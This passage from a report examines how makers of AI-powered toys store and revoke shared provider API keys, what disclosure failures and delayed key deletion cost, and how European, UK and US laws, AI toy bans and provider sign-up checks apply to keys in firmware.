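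A manufacturer without a relay has to look for cruder signs of misuse, such as requests for a model its toys never use or replies much longer than a child would listen to. Request counts for each key are probably a better warning than Google's graphs of total cost, which can be up to 24 hours out of date. At $1,715 an hour, a thief could spend more than $41,000 in that time.

### Revoking a key that every device shares

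OpenAI and Google advise customers to create a new key, switch their software to it, check that it works and only then disable the old one. Anthropic tells customers who suspect a leak to revoke the key immediately. The difference is small when the key is on a relay, because switching takes minutes, but replacing a key in firmware can take weeks.

A company might have 100,000 devices that all contain the same provider key, 5% of which have been offline for a month. If the company revokes the key before it has an update ready, all 100,000 devices lose the AI service. If it waits until the 95,000 connected devices have updated, only the other 5,000 lose it. Those devices can recover when their owners next switch them on, provided they can download the update without the revoked key.

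Waiting longer would spare some of the 5,000 owners an interruption, but it would be expensive. If half the offline devices came back online within another 30 days, waiting would help 2,500 owners. In those 30 days, a thief spending $1,715 an hour would run up about $1.2 million in charges, or $494 for each owner spared. The company could buy all 2,500 owners a new toy at $70 each for $175,000.

Deciding whether to revoke the old key is harder earlier, while the connected devices still depend on it. If the engineers need a week to prepare the update, the same thief would cost the company about $288,000, or $2.88 for each of 100,000 toys. Some companies might pay that to keep the toys talking. But if the key also gives access to children's recordings, the company should revoke it at once.

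The update should move the devices to a relay or to short-lived tokens. It shouldn't contain another shared provider key, because whoever extracted the first one could probably extract its replacement.

This problem mostly disappears if each device has its own certificate. If someone copies a device's private key, the manufacturer can revoke that device's certificate and the other 99,999 continue to work. Replacing a provider key on a relay doesn't involve the devices, but a careless change can still interrupt service, as Rabbit's briefly did. The relay should start using the new key before the manufacturer revokes the old one.

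### Deleted keys that still work

A revoked key can keep working for several minutes. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (May 2026) reported creating and deleting ten standard Google keys and sending several requests a second with each until Google stopped accepting it. The deletions took between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes to take full effect, with a median of about 16.

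One minute after a key was deleted, Google still accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another. Leon's explanation is that the deletion spreads gradually through Google's servers. The newer Gemini keys stopped working after about a minute, and service account keys after about five seconds.

At $1,715 an hour, 23 minutes of use would cost about $657. That is much less than leaving a key active for a month would cost, but a thief could also use the time to copy files. Leon advises customers to assume that a deleted Google key will work for another 30 minutes and to watch its usage during that time. Google reopened the report on 22 May as a top-priority bug, so it may have shortened the delay since.

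### Updates and overlapping credentials

The manufacturer signs each update with a private key so that a device can tell its updates from anyone else's. The device checks the signature with a public key installed on it at the factory. It should also refuse old versions, or an attacker could reinstall signed firmware with a known fault.

A signature shows who approved an update but not whether someone tampered with the code beforehand. Demir and colleagues found a firmware developer's GitHub token on a website. The developer at first thought the token could only read public code. If someone had used it to change the firmware unnoticed, the developer might have signed and distributed the result as usual. The developer revoked the token and found no sign of malicious changes.

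The signing key is even harder to replace than a provider key, because every device contains the matching public key. Manufacturers can prepare for a leak by storing a second public key in each device and keeping the matching private key offline.

When a device's certificate is replaced, the server needs to accept both the old and new ones for a period. A few weeks may be enough for a device in daily use, but a toy bear can spend a year in a warehouse and another in a cupboard. The server could let a bear with an expired certificate connect only to request a new one. If certificates are being replaced because old keys have leaked, relying on the expired certificate isn't safe, and the owner should have to confirm the request in the companion app.

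### Resale and factory reset

A factory reset should erase the Wi-Fi password, stored conversations and any provider key the owner supplied. It should usually leave the device's own private key in place, or the device won't be able to identify itself to the manufacturer again.

Erasing a smart toy before selling it doesn't remove the link to the seller's account on the manufacturer's server. If that link remains, the seller's app might keep showing what the buyer's child says to the toy. The buyer could also receive the previous child's history. When the toy changes owners, the server should unlink the old account, give the new owner no access to old transcripts, and notify the previous owner in case someone stole the toy.

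A seller may have copied the private key before the sale, and a reset can't erase that copy. It is safest for the bear to create a new key pair when the buyer enrols it, and for the server to revoke the old certificate. A seller who kept the old key might try to enrol first, so the server should also require something that only the person holding the bear can do, such as pressing a button during setup.

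### When the manufacturer closes or ends support

If a toymaker closes, its toys lose the AI service whether they use a relay or contain a provider key, because nobody is paying for the relay or the provider account. The risk may be greater when a company ends support but keeps its provider account open, because a key in old firmware could still work with no one watching the usage or able to send an update. The company should revoke the key on the day support ends and tell owners the date well in advance.

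The company should also delete conversations it no longer needs and keep its domain names registered for several years. Keeping them registered would cost very little. If a name expires, a stranger can register it and receive whatever the old toys send. Ordinary TLS wouldn't prevent this, since the new owner can get a valid certificate for the name.

A final update could let owners connect the toy to their own provider account or to a server at home. The company has to release it while it still has engineers and its signing key, so waiting until it has run out of money will probably be too late.

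### Why warnings go unanswered

Many warnings never reach anyone. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails about exposed credentials on websites, and 58% bounced. They wrote to common addresses, such as those beginning "security" or "webmaster", and to any contact listed in a site's security.txt file, which gives researchers a standard place to look for one. Even after searching by hand for contacts at the most important organizations, they reached only 71% of the intended recipients.

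They received 70 replies written by people, equal to about 4% of the sites they reached. Some owners acted on the warning without replying, including a national energy company and a supplier to a country's banks, which both revoked their credentials.

Of the 53 recipients who acknowledged the problem, 39 hadn't known about it. Others had known but hadn't acted, and some thought the exposed key was harmless. Several of those who thought it harmless were wrong about what their key could do, so a manufacturer should check a key's permissions before dismissing a warning about it.

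A large company can respond to a report and still reject it. Google initially closed Leon's report about deleted keys as something it wouldn't fix, and it had earlier treated old map keys' access to Gemini as intended behaviour at first. Both disputes were over whether the system was faulty or working as designed.

Small device makers often have nobody whose job is to read security reports. Joel had to try a support address and then LinkedIn to warn Bondu. A security.txt file and an address that someone checks even at weekends would be an inexpensive improvement. A brand that sells another company's firmware also needs a contact at the supplier, because it may not be able to make the repair itself.

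A researcher who reports a leaked key to the manufacturer and gets no answer can report it to the cloud provider, which can disable the key without the manufacturer's help. That would stop the theft but might also stop thousands of toys from talking. It makes sense to try the manufacturer first, but to wait only a few days rather than the customary 90, because anyone who finds a working key can use it immediately.

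## What do laws, standards and provider terms require?

The clearest ban on putting a provider key in firmware is in a voluntary European technical standard. The UK made parts of that standard law, but not the part about hard-coded secrets. An EU law with broader duties should cover the key, but most of it doesn't apply until December 2027.

### The European standard

*EN 303 645* (2020), from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for internet-connected consumer devices. Provision 5.4-3, as reproduced in a template from the documentation tool StrictDoc, forbids "hard-coded critical security parameters" in a device's software source code.

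A provider key almost certainly counts as a critical security parameter. ETSI gives passwords and secret cryptographic keys as examples, and its explanatory text includes API keys for remote services among the credentials that people can find by taking a product apart. ETSI also warns that simple obfuscation is easy to break.

The next provision, 5.4-4, requires secrets that protect a device's communication with its associated services to be unique to each device, and ETSI counts other companies' APIs among those services. If 50,000 bears share one OpenAI key, they fail this test regardless of how the key got there. This mostly resolves the objection that the previous rule covers only source code, which a manufacturer might raise if its build system added the key later, as happened with the GitHub token in Hanwha's camera firmware.

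ETSI also covers the better design, in which each bear has its own identity. Provision 5.4-2 requires a hard-coded identity used for security to resist physical, electrical and software tampering.

Much of the standard depends on judgement. Pen Test Partners' *EN 303 645 is the baseline, not the finish line* says a manufacturer still has to decide what counts as good practice for its own product. The firm often tests products late in development, when the manufacturer is trying to finish its security work before launch. Moving from a shared key to a relay at that stage means building a server and changing the firmware, so a manufacturer that first reads section 5.4 shortly before launch may be tempted to keep the shared key.

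### The UK left API keys out

The UK government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) requires a device's passwords to be unique to each product or chosen by the user. It does not count cryptographic keys or "application programming interface keys" as passwords. A toy bear's manufacturer, for example, can therefore put the same provider key in every bear without breaking the password rule.

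The exclusion makes some sense because the rule targets factory logins that let a stranger access somebody's camera, whereas a leaked provider key usually harms the manufacturer first.

The exclusion may also cover an IMEI that a relay accepts as proof, as IKKO's relay reportedly did. The regulations forbid passwords derived from serial numbers unless the manufacturer uses a sound cryptographic method. But the UK government defines an API key as a string used to "identify and authenticate a particular user, product, or application". An IMEI sent to a relay fits that definition quite well, so the ban probably doesn't apply to it.

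A manufacturer can also comply by following certain ETSI provisions or through certain Japanese and Singaporean security labels. The ETSI provisions cover passwords, reporting and update periods, and none comes from section 5.4. The regulations cite the 2020 edition of the standard, but ETSI has since published a newer one, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024).

Two other duties would help after a leak. The manufacturer must publish a contact for security reports and say when the person reporting can expect an acknowledgement and progress updates. It must also publish how long, at minimum, it will provide security updates, and it can't shorten that period later. The law doesn't set a minimum length for the period, so a toymaker could promise one month.

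### The EU's radio and cybersecurity rules

A toy with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth is radio equipment under EU law. A 2022 regulation added cybersecurity requirements for such equipment if it connects to the internet. Manufacturers must prevent harm to networks and protect personal data, and devices that transfer money need protection against fraud. The EU postponed these requirements by a year, to August 2025.

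Most manufacturers show compliance through the EN 18031 family of standards. iTeh's *EN 18031-1:2024* (2024), a catalogue entry for the first part, lists ETSI's standard as a related baseline and better key management as a benefit. EN 18031-1 calls for secure storage of confidential security parameters and restricts the use of identical preinstalled values for cryptographic keys. A provider key is more like a confidential security parameter than a cryptographic key, because the device sends it like a password and doesn't encrypt anything with it. So a manufacturer might satisfy the standard by encrypting a shared key in storage, even though a determined owner could still recover it.

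The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, control access to those products and protect the confidentiality of stored data, personal or not. A shared provider key that any skilled buyer can extract seems to violate at least one of these requirements, though the Act doesn't mention such keys.

The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs in order to work, which includes a relay. A toymaker that moved its key to a relay but let anyone use the relay would probably still be in breach of the Act. The AI provider's model is less likely to count as part of the toy, since the toymaker neither designed it nor runs it.

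Internet-connected talking toys are on the Act's list of "important" products. Their manufacturers can assess their own compliance if they follow approved standards in full, but otherwise need an outside assessment. Manufacturers will normally have to provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's reporting duty started earlier, in September 2026. Manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, including products already on sale. If a thief took a provider key from a bear sold in Germany and ran up charges, the toymaker would probably have to report it, even though the duty not to sell the bear in that condition hadn't started.

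### The United States

The US has no general federal law on the security of consumer devices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary baseline, IR 8425, in 2022. It covers the whole product, including the companion app and the manufacturer's servers, and calls for protecting stored and transmitted data. A provider key is stored data, so the baseline covers it in principle but has no ban as specific as ETSI's. The *Long List of Security Requirements*, a comparison by Japan's economy ministry (METI), matches one of NIST's access controls to the UK and ETSI rules on default passwords.

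The Cyber Trust Mark was meant to show shoppers which devices meet this baseline. The Federal Communications Commission approved the label in 2024, but the programme's lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025. The label is voluntary, so a toymaker that stores a key in its firmware does not have to apply.

California's law on connected devices requires each device to have reasonable security features, suited to what it does and the information it holds, that protect the device and any information in it from unauthorised access. A provider key is information in the device, so a prosecutor could argue that an easily extracted key breaks the law. But the only feature the law describes in detail is a unique password or a login that the user sets up. Customers can't sue under the law.

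The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2017 it sued D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, over failings that included hard-coded login credentials and a private software-signing key left on a public website. The judge dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim because the agency hadn't shown actual harm to consumers, but allowed some of the deception claims about D-Link's security advertising to proceed. D-Link settled in 2019 and agreed to a security programme with outside assessments.

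That ruling would be a problem for the FTC in a case about a leaked provider key, since the manufacturer normally pays the bill. The FTC would have a better case if the manufacturer had advertised strong security, or if the key also gave access to children's conversations. The FTC's children's privacy rule requires companies to have a written programme for securing data from children under 13. This would apply to an open staff console like Bondu's, but not to a key that could only be used to request new replies from a model.

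The FTC is also studying AI companion products. In a March 2026 letter, a group of senators asked the agency to use its full authority against companies that engage in unfair or deceptive practices with AI toys (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

### Laws on AI toys

California and New York have chosen to ban AI toys temporarily instead of setting security rules for them. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows that California's ban became law on 10 September. The ban covers making and selling toys with a companion chatbot, and according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, it applies to toys for children under 16. The section of the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* sets no requirements for keys, logins or data.

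Hughes (2026) reports in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that New York's governor signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in November. The ban covers talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots, according to King (2026) in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day for each violation. The main US toymakers' group opposes moratoriums and would prefer further study, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026).

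These bans apply equally to a toy bear that uses a well-protected relay and one with a provider key in its firmware. If they reduce the number of toys, they will also reduce the number of exposed keys in toys, but they give makers of other devices, such as AI earbuds, no reason to change anything.

Maryland considered a bill that was closer to a security rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act*, it would have required toymakers to collect as little data from children as possible, encrypt all of it and assess each toy before selling it. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* lists a House hearing on 3 March 2026 as the latest step. The encryption requirement would have applied to children's data, not the manufacturer's credentials.

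New York has a new security law for connected baby monitors, which Holt (2026) mentions as a separate law in *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*. It appears to be a bill that, according to the New York State Senate's summary, bans internet-connected monitors that lack certain features to prevent unauthorised access. A similar law for AI toys could require each toy to have its own credential.

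| Rule | When it applies | Does it reach a provider key in firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Voluntary | Yes |
| NIST IR 8425 | Voluntary | In general terms, as stored data |
| California's connected device law | Since 1 January 2020 | Arguably |
| UK product security regulations | Since 29 April 2024 | No, the password rule excludes API keys |
| EU radio equipment rules | Since 1 August 2025, postponed from 2024 | Partly, through secure storage |
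| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Since 11 September 2026 | Probably, once someone exploits the key |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | From 11 December 2027 | Probably |
| California's AI toy ban | Expected from 1 January 2027, until 1 January 2031 | No, it bans the toy |
| New York's AI toy ban | From 22 February 2027, for five years | No, it bans the toy |

### What the providers' rules say about keys

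OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all tell developers to keep API keys secret and out of software that runs on users' devices. OpenAI's and Anthropic's JavaScript libraries won't run in a web browser with an ordinary key unless the developer turns on a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". This warning is useful to website developers, but an engineer writing a device's firmware would probably use different software and never see it.

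Google's general terms for its APIs require developers to keep their credentials confidential and forbid embedding them in open-source projects. OpenAI's business terms forbid customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys. A manufacturer that sells a toy bear with an API key inside has arguably transferred the key, though it could reply that it sold a toy and never meant the buyer to have the key.

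In practice, providers mostly act against the leaked key rather than the developer. Google and Anthropic disable leaked keys they learn about, and OpenAI warns that it may do so automatically. The manufacturer can usually create a new key and keep using the service, and could even put that key in the next version of the firmware.

The best-known suspension of a toymaker was over what its toy said. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, the Singapore-based maker of the Kumma teddy bear, after PIRG found that the bear would explain how to find and light matches and talk about sex in detail.

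### How little a toymaker had to show

PIRG then investigated how easily a toymaker could get access to the models. Its March 2026 report describes signing up as a developer with five AI companies. According to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the group used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", and most of the companies asked only for an email address, a credit card and a ticked box accepting the terms.

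Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG "no substantive vetting questions". Only Anthropic asked how PIRG meant to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built, on three platforms, a chatbot that acted like a child's teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes on each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three providers as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so PIRG was able to build the bear on Anthropic's platform even though Anthropic had asked about minors.

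Google's terms forbid using Gemini in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use it. OpenAI allows children's products. It told PIRG that it has strict policies against harming minors, that "these rules apply to every developer using our API", and that it runs automated checks for violations.

PIRG investigated child safety and didn't test how toymakers store their keys. But a form that asked for an email address and a credit card would not have stopped a company that planned to put the same key in 50,000 toy bears.

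FoloToy's case also shows why a suspension may not last. FoloToy was still advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1 when PIRG did its research, although OpenAI said FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests FoloToy might have opened an account under another name or used one of OpenAI's openly available models. PIRG thought the advertising might be false.

### Would enforcement reach cheap imports?

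Optimism is most justified for established companies. A brand that sells across Europe can't easily ignore a fine of up to €15 million, and it has offices and importers that regulators can reach and a reputation to protect. For such a company, building a relay before December 2027 is cheaper than arguing about whether a shared key is an exploitable vulnerability.

Sellers of cheap imported toys have less to lose. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported at least 28 AI toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing, more than two years after the UK's security regulations took effect. This suggests that many sellers either don't know the rules or don't expect anyone to check, though it doesn't show that any of the toys contained a provider key. New York's maximum daily penalty equals the price of about 214 toys at $70 each, which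 would worry a shop in the state more than an online seller overseas.

Providers may not know these companies either. In December 2025, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with the toymaker Alilo and had seen no API activity from its domain, according to the Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. A supplier could still have been using its own account on Alilo's behalf. Almost a year later, Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that Alilo's bunny was one of two toys that gave sexually explicit answers when PIRG tested seven.

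Shops can act faster than regulators. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, found that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys flagged in PIRG's November report within days of its publication. But finding a key takes a technical test, while a shop can hear an explicit answer by talking to the toy. Retailers would have to ask suppliers for evidence of such a test, and a small marketplace seller might relist the toy under another name.

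Providers have an advantage over shops and regulators because a toy using their model must contact them every time a child speaks. When Google stopped accepting unrestricted Gemini keys in June 2026, the change applied to every toy that used one, wherever the manufacturer was, without an inspector having to find the company first.

A provider could use the same position to look for keys in firmware. A key on a relay is used from a few internet addresses, while a key in 50,000 toy bears is used from thousands of homes. This pattern wouldn't prove that the key was in a toy, since a key in a phone app would look similar, but the provider's advice would be the same. The provider could warn the customer and set a deadline for moving to short-lived tokens, which would disrupt families less than blocking the key without notice.

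Some sellers would avoid provider checks by running an openly available model on their own server. They would then have no provider key to leak, though they could still leave the server open to strangers. For other sellers, provider checks seem more likely than laws to change how a $70 toy bear is built, because its manufacturer may never have read the relevant law. Providers could start by asking on the sign-up form whether the key will be stored on a device that someone else owns.
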